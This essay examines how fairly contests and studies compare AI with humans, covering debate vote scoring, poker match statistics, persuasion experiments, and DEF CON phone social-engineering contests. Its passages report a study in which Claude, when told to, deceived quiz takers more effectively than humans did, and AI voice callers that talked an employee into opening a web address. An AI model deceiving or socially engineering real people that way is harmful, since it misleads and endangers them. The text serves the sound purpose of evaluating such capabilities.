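The final vote is an unfair measure because Project Debater began with 79 percent of the audience on its side. Counting only the change in votes removes that head start, but it puts the speaker on the popular side at a disadvantage, because a score that starts near its maximum has little room to rise (a ceiling effect). Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in their Nature paper on Project Debater, *An autonomous debating system*, that the machine had only 21 percent of the audience left to win over, while Natarajan had 87 percent.

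The ceiling could explain why Project Debater lost support, and not just why it failed to gain any, because Natarajan had far more people to convert. Suppose the two speakers were equally persuasive, and each converted a quarter of the people who were not already on their side. Support for the subsidies would fall from 79 to 64.5 percent, and opposition would rise from 13 to 31.5 percent. The actual figures were 62 and 30 percent, so two equally persuasive speakers could have produced nearly the same vote, and Natarajan would still have won under the rules.

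Natarajan may well have been the better debater, but the vote is not good evidence of it. If the sides had been reversed, the same rule would have favoured the machine. Slonim explains in *Project Debater*, a set of slides about the system, that IBM chose the motion from its test set because it seemed likely to produce a meaningful debate. A motion on which the audience was evenly divided would have given both speakers equal room to gain votes.

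The knowledge question was also biased, in the machine's favor. Project Debater assembled its speeches largely from a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles, so it had plenty of studies and statistics to cite. Natarajan argued that the money could do more good elsewhere and that subsidies were a handout to the middle class. People could easily learn more from the machine and still find his objection decisive. Fortune (2019) wrote that IBM had come close to showing that machines can beat people, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-point swing toward Natarajan unless one also counts the knowledge question.

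IBM had announced beforehand that the change in votes would decide the debate, so Natarajan's win was legitimate. IBM had used the same rule the year before, when it favored the machine more. Project Debater won one of its two public debates in 2018 and almost tied the other, according to Scientific American. Amer reports that the win, on telemedicine, came from nine people who changed their minds. A win, a near tie and a loss, on different motions and before different audiences, are too few results to estimate how often the system would win.

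Slonim and colleagues also ran a much larger test outside live debates. For 78 motions, they collected opening speeches from Project Debater, other automatic systems and expert human debaters. Fifteen raters read each speech without knowing its source and rated how good an opening speech it was from 1 to 5. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems and close to the human experts, though significantly below them.

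In a second test, 20 raters read a longer exchange on each of the 78 motions and rated whether the machine's side had given a decent performance. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 motions. This time the comparison was with deliberately weak alternatives, such as a rebuttal from a debate on a different motion, rather than a human debater.

With 78 motions, one lucky topic can no longer decide the result. Slonim and colleagues also tested 36 new motions to check whether they had gradually tuned the system to the first set, and found little sign that they had. But the raters judged the quality of written speeches, and nobody measured whether the speeches changed the raters' minds. The large test therefore provides good evidence that Project Debater could produce decent speeches on many topics, but hardly any about how persuasive the system was.

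### Poker and the disputed tie

Slonim's slides describe chess and Go as lying in AI's "comfort zone", partly because it is easy to know who won. Poker is also easy to score, since players count chips and every chip is worth the same. It involves deception too, because players cannot see each other's cards and can bluff by betting heavily on weak hands. A player who bluffed all the time would soon be caught, so a good program has to mix its bluffs with honest bets. Unlike chess and Go, poker also involves a great deal of luck, and researchers who staged matches between programs and professionals had to find ways of dealing with it.

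These matches were played at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones and can bet any amount up to all their chips. In April and May 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino against four of the best human specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead in total. Three of them beat the program, and Les lost by 80,482 chips.

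The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". Tuomas Sandholm, who led the development of Claudico, described the tie as a tremendous achievement. *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*, in the poker magazine Card Player, reported a human victory and mentioned the tie only as the university's opinion.

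Sam Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, also thought the humans had won. Poker players measure results in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, and in this match it was 100 chips. The humans won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), Ganzfried called this "a relatively decisive win" and noted that it was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not the 95 percent level. Two equal sides would produce a margin at least that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

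Calling this result a "statistical tie" is misleading. From Ganzfried's figures, the 95% confidence interval for the humans' true advantage ran from slightly below zero to somewhere between 18 and 20 big blinds per 100 hands. The data were as compatible with a human advantage twice as large as the one observed as they were with equal sides. To establish a tie, the researchers would have needed to show that any difference was too small to matter. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) note in *AIVAT* that professionals regard a margin of more than 9 big blinds as "huge", but the match left the result on the edge of significance.

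Whether the $732,713 lead was luck depends on how widely the results of individual hands vary and on how many hands the players play. The lead looks tiny next to the $170 million that the two sides bet in all, according to the press release (no real money changed hands), but that total has no bearing on whether the lead was luck.

Both descriptions were partly true. The humans won the match, and the evidence that they were the better players was fairly strong but fell short of the usual standard. It was much stronger than the evidence from the John Henry match, where luck alone would produce the gap in objectives almost half the time.

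### How mirrored deals remove the luck of the cards

The organisers of the 2015 match had already removed much of the luck by using mirrored deals, also called duplicate scoring. They put the four professionals into two pairs. When one partner played a hand against Claudico, the other played the same deal with the two sides' cards swapped, so each side got the good cards once and the bad cards once. The partners played in different rooms, presumably so that neither could learn what the other had been dealt.

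In an example from Ganzfried, a human holding two aces beats the computer's two kings and wins $5,000. In the mirrored hand, the computer has the aces, a second human has the kings, and the computer wins $10,000. Both sides won with the better cards, but the computer won more with them. Over the two hands it is $5,000 ahead, which is a better indication of who played well than either hand alone.

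A simple model shows why this works. Let s be the computer's average advantage from skill, c the benefit that the computer gets from the cards, and e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> whatever other luck affects each hand:

first hand: s + c + e<sub>1</sub>

mirrored hand: s − c + e<sub>2</sub>

average: s + (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2

In practice, mirrored deals cancel out the luck of the cards only imperfectly, because two humans may play the same cards differently and build pots of different sizes. Other luck also remains, for example when a player happens to bluff at the wrong moment. The 2015 match could therefore end without a clear answer even after 80,000 hands with mirrored deals.

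After the 2015 match, Les called the program's improvement over the previous eight months "huge", and the university's press release suggested that the program might need only another year to play clearly better than the professionals. Less than two years later, in January 2017, the university's new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les, Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The organisers again used mirrored deals, and the university said beforehand that the professionals had agreed to play more hands to improve the chance of a statistically significant result. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

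The program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) calculated that two equal sides would produce a margin this large only about twice in 10,000 matches. Each of the four humans lost to the program. They had good reason to try, because $120,000 of their $200,000 prize pool depended on how much better each player did than the worst of the four.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so playing 50 percent more hands made the estimate only about 1.2 times as precise. The winning margin, which was 1.6 times as large as in 2015, contributed more to the certainty of the result. Still, the extra hands might have settled the earlier dispute, because the humans' win would just have reached the 95 percent confidence level if they had kept up their 2015 margin for 120,000 hands.

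Brown and Sandholm's figure assumes that the hands were independent and that conditions stayed the same throughout. Neither assumption was quite true. Each night Libratus worked out better replies to some of the bets its opponents had used most, so the humans faced a slightly different program each morning. Human play changes too, and Polk remarked in 2015 that losing a large bet might rattle a person for several hands, though it never seemed to affect Claudico. But the margin was so large that a moderate error in these assumptions would not change the conclusion.

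Kim lost less than the other three humans did in the 120,000-hand match against Libratus. But *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, a 2020 paper on a later program that also played against Kim, explains that there was too much luck involved to compare the four humans with each other. Ranking a dozen teams in a phone contest on 22 minutes each is a harder comparison, made with far less evidence.

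### Doing more with fewer hands

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, a method for removing more of the luck from the result after the match. If a program receives a pair of aces, its expected winnings go up before anyone has made a decision. AIVAT estimates that increase and subtracts it from the program's result. When the program receives poor cards, AIVAT adds to the result. Over many hands these corrections average out to zero, so they favour neither side, and the adjusted result depends more on how the players played.

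AIVAT makes similar corrections for the program's random choices. A good poker program might bluff with a certain hand 30 percent of the time, so whether it bluffs on a particular occasion is luck. Because the researchers know the program's probabilities, they can account for what it would have done on average, including with other cards it might have held. They cannot do this for a human opponent, because nobody knows the human's probabilities.

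In a match between a program and humans, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by 85 percent. Because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the same conclusion required about 44 times fewer hands. DeepStack, a program that played professionals in late 2016, used AIVAT and got statistically significant results against individual players after a few hours of play with each. Libratus, which used more basic corrections, needed nearly three weeks to get a significant result against its four opponents together.

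Debate organisers could use mirroring too. Two speakers could debate the same motion twice, before two similar audiences, and switch sides in between, so that each argues the popular side once. In the preschool debate, this would have shown whether Natarajan gained votes because of his speaking or because of the side he was on.

A phone contest cannot copy the method exactly. An employee who has already told one caller about the antivirus program may be suspicious when a second caller asks about it. The organisers also cannot calculate how helpful an employee was going to be in the way that AIVAT calculates the value of a pair of aces. They can have both sides call different branches of the same chain, but most of the luck will average out only over a large number of calls.

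Removing luck makes a comparison more precise, but it can't make up for unsuitable opponents. Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals DeepStack defeated did not specialise in the two-player game.

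## Which humans and which machine are being compared

The claim that "AI beats humans" is incomplete without details of who the humans were, how they prepared, what they earned and how the machine was set up.

### What the machine consists of

The machine contestant is a system that includes the model, its prompt, any tools the model can use, and the work of the people who assembled it. The prompt made a large difference in the Turing tests.

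Software around a model can matter too. *MA²P* (2026) compared models working alone with the same models inside a framework of AI agents designed for persuasion. An AI judge and two human judges generally preferred the framework's messages. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the human judges were two computer science students who read 200 examples each, and preferring a message is not the same as being persuaded by it. But because the models were the same, the preference must come from the framework.

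People can also contribute to a machine's performance long before the contest. IBM trained Project Debater on more than 30,000 statements that human reviewers had rated for persuasiveness (Fortune, 2019). When it debated at the Cambridge Union in November 2019, each team had one machine and two people, so a win for either team would have been weak evidence of what the machine could do by itself.

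The AI models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also had this kind of help. The researchers used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and for the policy debates they told every model to persuade by providing information, the instruction that had worked best in an earlier study. Their main result is therefore about several leading models with a well-tested prompt. A model simply asked to be persuasive might have done worse.

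### What the humans are a sample of

Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers scrutinise a machine's score much more often than the human score beside it. Buckner worries about "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring machines and animals against an inflated idea of what people can do. A contest can just as easily set the human standard too low, because a weak human team makes the machine look more capable than it is.

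*H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract puzzles, is unusually explicit that its averages describe the typical performance of a paid worker on one website at one rate of pay. It also notes that better pay for correct answers or more time pressure might have changed those averages. The same limits apply to persuasion studies, where a participant paid a flat fee has little reason to try hard, and someone who has never argued for a living may not know how to persuade people.

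### Five groups of persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing the AI against several kinds of people. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people as targets. Three measured attitudes to ten statements about British policy, and the fourth measured donations.

In the attitude experiments, the targets did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Each persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between that persuader's targets and people in the active control, who had a neutral chat, adjusted for initial agreement.

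The control doesn't affect the size of the AI's lead, because it cancels out when the researchers subtract the humans' effect from the AI's. They still need it to show how large that lead is relative to the humans' effect. A five-point lead makes the AI 10% more persuasive if the humans moved people by 50 points, but twice as persuasive if they moved them by five.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
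|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | the same, plus more research and about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

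The random laypeople came from Prolific and could win a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth. To find better laypeople, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, and every other group had to use those positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

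Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50, compared with the £15 they would have earned by matching the AI.

The choice of humans makes a large difference. The AI looks nearly three times as persuasive as random laypeople and about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. Both comparisons are accurate, and a headline could use either. It is harder to tell why the better groups did better, because the tournament winners, for instance, had more practice and better pay than the random laypeople as well as more demonstrated talent.

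The canvassers had long experience and earned almost six times as much per hour as the tournament winners, but did no better. Presumably much of what canvassers learn from talking to people in person is of little use in a chat window, while the tournament winners had qualified on the task they then performed.

The size of the AI's lead also depends on which AI conversations are included. Its 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across all three attitude experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters also comes from a single experiment, so coaching reduced the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, not from 4.6 as the table might suggest.

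Group averages could hide a few people who were as good as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such people and found no convincing case. A debater typically had fewer than 20 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely, so the researchers pulled each individual's estimate towards the group's average. The highest of the 318 adjusted estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Without the adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

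The humans also did no better when they told stories or listened than when they argued from facts, so their choice of method doesn't seem to explain why they lost. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions, and the AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points.

### An AI at human typing speed

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message, but their effect rose by only about one point, which is small enough to be chance.

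The researchers then handicapped the AI. Debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In a condition called Constrained AI, the software delayed each reply by about a minute and a half and the prompt asked for short messages.

Models do not keep to a word limit very reliably, so the researchers reset the requested length each day:

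next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations, the target for the rest is 45. The model's messages ended up averaging 55 words.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). That interval is narrow enough to make this a real tie, unlike the "statistical tie" in poker. The slowed AI's conversations also lasted as long as the fast AI's, so the fast AI did not win just by holding people's attention for more turns.

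### More claims, true or false

A longer message has room for more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to identify every checkable claim and look it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

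The targets' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven points.

The evidence is indirect because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and slowing the AI also changed its speed and the length of its responses. The number of claims also cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies they made only four or five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only matched the debaters, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have had more effect.

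Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, found the result encouraging. In comments that appear in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, people can only be persuaded of what someone can reasonably claim about reality. However, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones in these experiments, which makes his argument less reassuring. Targets whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were also hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied. The models varied widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

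### Is speed part of the ability?

The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters can be read in two ways. One is that speed is part of the ability, because an AI that chats with voters will produce 300 words in a second, and a campaign that uses it gains the full 4.1 points. The other is that the main experiment mostly measured typing speed, because the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute and would have needed almost nine minutes to match the length of the AI's reply.

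Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does on a given occasion (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall. Their clumsiness is a performance constraint that hid this knowledge.

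Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the constraints on each side. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. In one of Firestone's examples, image-recognition programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This looked like a bizarre mistake, but people who had to choose from such a list tended to agree with the programs. Firestone also mentions video games, where a program may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. Its odd-looking strategies may partly result from those advantages.

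The Constrained AI condition makes a species-fair comparison by putting human limits on the machine. The result suggests that the AI and the coached debaters were about equally good at choosing what to say in 55 words. This doesn't make the AI's lead an illusion. Firestone wanted to know whether machines and people have similar minds, and typing speed gets in the way of answering that. Someone who wants to know how many voters a campaign could win over has no reason to remove the AI's speed advantage.

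Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, cited in *Just aware enough* (2026), requires reliable success under "appropriate" conditions. People who disagree about the typing speed disagree about which conditions are appropriate, and that depends on the claim being tested. The fast AI is the right one for testing whether AI will out-persuade human staff in text chat. Testing whether AI argues better than people requires the slow AI, which tied with the humans.

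Even the first claim needs some caution. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Real campaign staff could paste in prepared paragraphs. The AI's speed advantage would also shrink in a spoken contest, because people talk several times faster than the debaters typed and a listener can take in only a limited amount of information. An AI caller at DEF CON could not use most of what gave the AI its lead in the typed debates.

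The comparison can also be unfair to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in experiments often get instructions and practice while models get neither. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) says that researchers almost always use the distinction to explain away a model's successes, and seldom to excuse its failures. Neither complaint applies strongly to the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, because the debaters had practice and research time and the models had a prompt that had been tested in earlier experiments.

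### Donations and the months afterwards

In the fourth experiment, targets received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. This choice involved real money, whereas a target can move a slider on a screen without caring much about the answer. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

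The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points over the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3, where a point is one percent of the bonus, or a penny. The 14.7-point difference has a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so there is little doubt that Claude did better. The claim that it was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

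This result makes it harder to dismiss the attitude experiments as people being polite to a chatbot. But the donation experiment had no slowed AI, so we can't tell whether speed was again responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the explanation for attitudes may not hold for donations.

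Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the policies once more, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, a result compatible with zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In a test with a second £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but its purpose was obvious and its results are less favorable to the AI than the original ones.

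A lead measured right after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to lasting influence. It is more informative when the persuader needs only one quick decision, such as a donation or a vote the same day.

Hackenburg and colleagues list several other limits. All the conversations were in text. The persuader and target were strangers, and the AI might have no advantage over a friend or family doctor. The targets were paid volunteers who had agreed to spend time in conversation, which few people would do for a political campaign. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the groups in the experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on public policy and on people in Britain and the United States, and the attitude experiments fit that description.

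### When the opponent can answer back

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier comparisons as contradictory, with some finding AI messages at least as persuasive as human ones and others finding them less persuasive. It attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context.

In debates staged by Belluzzo and colleagues, for example, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 51.2 percent of the raters' verdicts against 20 experienced human debaters and came sixth out of the 21 contestants by average score. Raters thought it clearer, more confident and more formal than the people, but scored the two sides about the same on most questions of substance, including how convincing they were and how good their evidence was.

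The percentage is less precise than it looks because the five verdicts on each debate are not independent. If the raters of each of the 100 debates had always agreed with one another, the confidence interval would run from about 41 to 61 percent. The ranking is even less reliable, since each human took part in only about five debates, so the model's sixth place means little. The model was roughly level with experienced debaters.

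This AI was an older model, from 2024, which may be enough to explain why it only drew level when the AI systems in the other experiments beat world champions. But the task and the measure were also different. In a debate, an opponent can challenge a doubtful statistic as soon as it appears, whereas the targets in the policy conversations mostly had to judge such claims alone, and they were bad at it. The debate raters mainly decided who had debated better, though they tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether human or machine, so winning and persuading were linked to some extent. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

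### Persuading people of something false

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not deception. Their persuaders argued for policies that reasonable people support and for donating to a real charity. Some of the AI's claims were false, but the score didn't depend on getting anyone to believe a falsehood.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid bonuses to the most accurate. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly told the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful.

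One question was whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. A human partner told to mislead said the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude said it was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had been Captain Cook's ship.

People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 percent with a human partner and 55 percent with Claude, a drop about twice as large. When the partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78 percent with a human and 82 percent with Claude.

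Liu and colleagues also report how often quiz takers gave the answer their partner wanted. When the partner wanted a wrong answer, they gave it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human. Neither figure is a rate of successful deception, because people working alone already got 30 percent of the questions wrong. For right answers, the figures were 89 and 85 percent. Claude's lead was smaller here partly because there was little room for scores to rise. When the researchers left out questions that almost everyone could answer unaided, Claude's lead was small enough to be due to chance for right answers but still about 10 points for wrong ones.

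Claude was better than the people at making others believe false things, but it would have failed an imitation contest. Of Claude's partners who gave an answer at the end of the quiz, 91 percent correctly said they had been talking to an AI. Only 49 percent of those with a human partner recognised a human.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with each question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had seen through one of its falsehoods followed its later advice much less often, whereas catching a human partner in one made no measurable difference. A contest with one question per target would therefore have given the AI a much larger lead than one with ten. In the policy conversations, targets had no known answers to check the AI's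 claims against, so they had fewer chances to catch it in a falsehood.

The choice of model also mattered. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than people at arguing for wrong answers but not clearly better at arguing for right ones. This comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the results from the earlier human persuaders rather than recruiting new people.

The two research groups also disagree about why the AI does better. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", and that this statistically accounted for part of its lead. The AI systems in the policy conversations used fewer of these words than the humans and still won. Length is a more consistent difference. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, even though its prompt asked for very concise messages. But Liu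 and colleagues did not test a slowed AI, and length alone did not clearly explain the lead when they considered several features of the writing together.

The human persuaders in the quiz had a reason to try, since the best 50 of 354 won an extra £10, but they had no training and no time to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues modelled the pay of their random laypeople on this study, and that group trailed the AI by more than any of their other groups did. The AI's lead in deception was measured only against amateurs, because neither study asked champion debaters or professional canvassers to argue for something they knew to be false.

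## What staging and publicity do to the evidence

Unlike the experiments on policy arguments, donations and quiz answers, public matches have an audience, and their organisers make some choices to please it. Showmanship here means any feature of a contest that the organisers keep because it pleases an audience or a sponsor.

Showmanship can change how contestants perform, how the jury scores them and which results the public hears about. A costume may help a nervous caller stay in character, even though the employee on the phone can't see it. It can also add to the team's score if the jury awards points for it, and the team may get into the news because of a good photograph of it.

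### The phone contest of 2025

DEF CON's organisers openly present their phone contest as partly a show. One official notice, *Social Engineering Community Village*, advertises it as an "edge-of-your-seat competition". In August 2025, eleven teams made their calls in front of about 300 people. Wintermeyer describes two large screens showing live pictures from the booth, where many callers wore heart-rate monitors so the audience could follow their pulse. Before each call, the callers told the audience their false story.

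The booth is soundproof, so the crowd can't affect the employee directly, but it can affect the caller. In DeleteMe's *This Week on What the Hack*, a podcast recorded at the contest, a member of a high-school team says they had been "so scared" beforehand, and that the fear had pushed them to improve their pretext. Ellis, one of the judges, says some contestants like to have fun with their calls while others focus on getting as much as they can in 22 minutes. A caller who plays for laughs may score less than the same person would in an empty office. In a match between people and AI callers, only the people feel this pressure. It could help either side, depending on whether an audience unsettles human callers or helps them concentrate.

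The jury gave extra points for disguises, which could not have helped deceive anyone over the telephone. The audience also voted online for a question to include in the list of objectives, such as which cartoon character the employee would take along on a bank robbery. The answer is useless to an attacker, but a caller who gets one has probably put the employee at ease. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed about trust*, a spectator's account of the 2026 contest, argues that silly questions make a call feel like ordinary conversation. The audience's question may therefore test a real skill, even though its purpose is to entertain.

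Contestants also jokingly "bribed" the jury with sweets, alcohol and expired vouchers. The gifts were given openly and are unlikely to have decided a win, but a jury that has just joked with a team knows whose performance it is rating. Researchers who rate performances try to keep raters from knowing this.

The running order affected the results. The team with the weakest research called first, which Wintermeyer considers a small advantage because the contest took place on a Friday and employees left for the weekend as the day went on. Good research therefore earned a team points but also a worse time slot. The entrants also weren't simply the best callers available. The high-school team had received its place as a prize, and Temple University's *2026 Prizes* (2026) offered another guaranteed place to the winners of a student competition.

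The organisers ban fear and pressure for ethical reasons rather than for showmanship, but the ban still affects what the contest can show about crime. Wintermeyer thinks it is the contest's largest departure from reality. CovertSwarm, a security-testing firm whose staff competed in 2026, reports in *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34 and Black Hat* (2026) that urgency and a human touch beat elaborate scripts in live vishing challenges. If mild urgency works that well, callers who could threaten people would probably get more out of some of them. Costume points raise a team's score and the ban probably lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

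Wintermeyer estimated that about 70 percent of the calls were productive. Contestants could choose whom to call and try again after a refusal, so it doesn't follow that 70 percent of employees would talk to such a caller. One contestant told DeleteMe that he had chosen Starbucks branches in the American South, at a quiet time of day, because he expected the staff to be friendly and have time to talk. When someone turned down the high-school team, they rang another number and reached an employee who answered everything. Criminals can also pick their targets and try again, so the estimate is a better guide to what a persistent caller can achieve than to how careful the average employee is.

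### The first Battle of the Bots

On the second day, five teams entered AI callers in a separate contest called the Battle of the Bots. There was no human opponent, so the ranking could show which bot the jury preferred but not whether any of them was as good as a person. The jury gave marks for technical innovation and creativity as well as points for objectives. Those marks make sense if the organisers want to encourage new ideas, but they also mean that the winner may not have been the bot that got the most information. DirectDefense, the security company whose team won, gives no scores for its own bot or anyone else's.

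Wintermeyer heard bots take several seconds to reply. One insulted the person it had called, and others kept repeating the same question. DirectDefense claims that its bot replied in under 0.8 seconds and sounded natural. Both accounts could be accurate, since Wintermeyer was describing the whole field. Some teams had their bots give an excuse for the pauses at the start of the call, much as Weintraub's whimsical topic had excused a weakness in 1991.

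It is also unclear how much the bots did by themselves. The rules forbade the human operators to speak during a call, and DirectDefense describes the bots as working without human intervention. But it also says that operators could "monitor and manage" them from the booth, and that its control panel could switch between three agents with different personalities. It doesn't say whether anyone switched agents during a call. The same panel put memes on the contest screen for the audience.

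The most important result was a single call in which a bot persuaded an employee to open a web address. DirectDefense says that its own bot did this and also got the employee to read back an error code. One such call is enough to show that an AI caller built from commercial services, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, could get a person to take a potentially dangerous step. It doesn't show how often this would work, because neither account gives the number of calls the bots made.

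The Social Engineering Community (2026), which runs these events, listed the Battle of the Bots again in its programme for August 2026. OneSource and CovertSwarm describe human callers at that year's event, but neither mentions the bots or gives any scores. Scores from 2026 would be a far better guide to today's AI callers than anything from the first contest, because language models have improved so much since GPT-4o.

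### Who judges whom

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement affects a result also has something else to gain from it. It exists even if that person judges fairly, so pointing it out does not accuse them of bias.

At DEF CON the same people have organised, entered and judged the contests. In 2024 the two organisers competed against AI callers that Carpenter had helped to build. In 2025 Carpenter and one of those organisers, Stephanie Carruthers, judged the Battle of the Bots with Rachel Tobac, who runs another security company. By then Carpenter had said in print that AI callers could match experienced human ones.

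The human contest has overlaps too. *Social Engineering Community Vishing Competition (SECVC)* (2023), that year's official notice, lists Stephanie Carruthers as a judge and her husband JC as a coach, along with the previous year's winners. This would matter most if some teams got more help than others, which is less of a worry because McKay describes coaching as something the organisers provide for the qualifying teams in general.

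Many of the people involved also earn their living from the problem the contests demonstrate. JC Carruthers is president of a security firm, Stephanie Carruthers works for IBM's security division, and Carpenter works for KnowBe4, which sells training and simulated attacks. The 2025 winners were consultants who test clients' defences. Entrants also included a company specialising in AI voice phishing and a technology YouTuber with nearly 4 million subscribers.

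These people have little obvious reason to prefer one bot to another, but most of them gain if the public concludes AI callers are dangerous. IBM advertises its AI security software on the same page as its podcast about the 2024 match. Carpenter follows an account of that match with a plug for a forthcoming book, and the page also offers a free KnowBe4 security test. CovertSwarm mentions its prizes while arguing for the kind of continuous testing it sells.

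None of this shows that a judge marked anyone unfairly. Most people who know enough about vishing to judge it probably work in security, and a jury of outsiders might miss much of what a skilled caller does. The organisers' interests are also mixed. Stephanie Carruthers told DeleteMe that her favourite moments are when an employee becomes suspicious and stops the caller, and that the crowd applauds.

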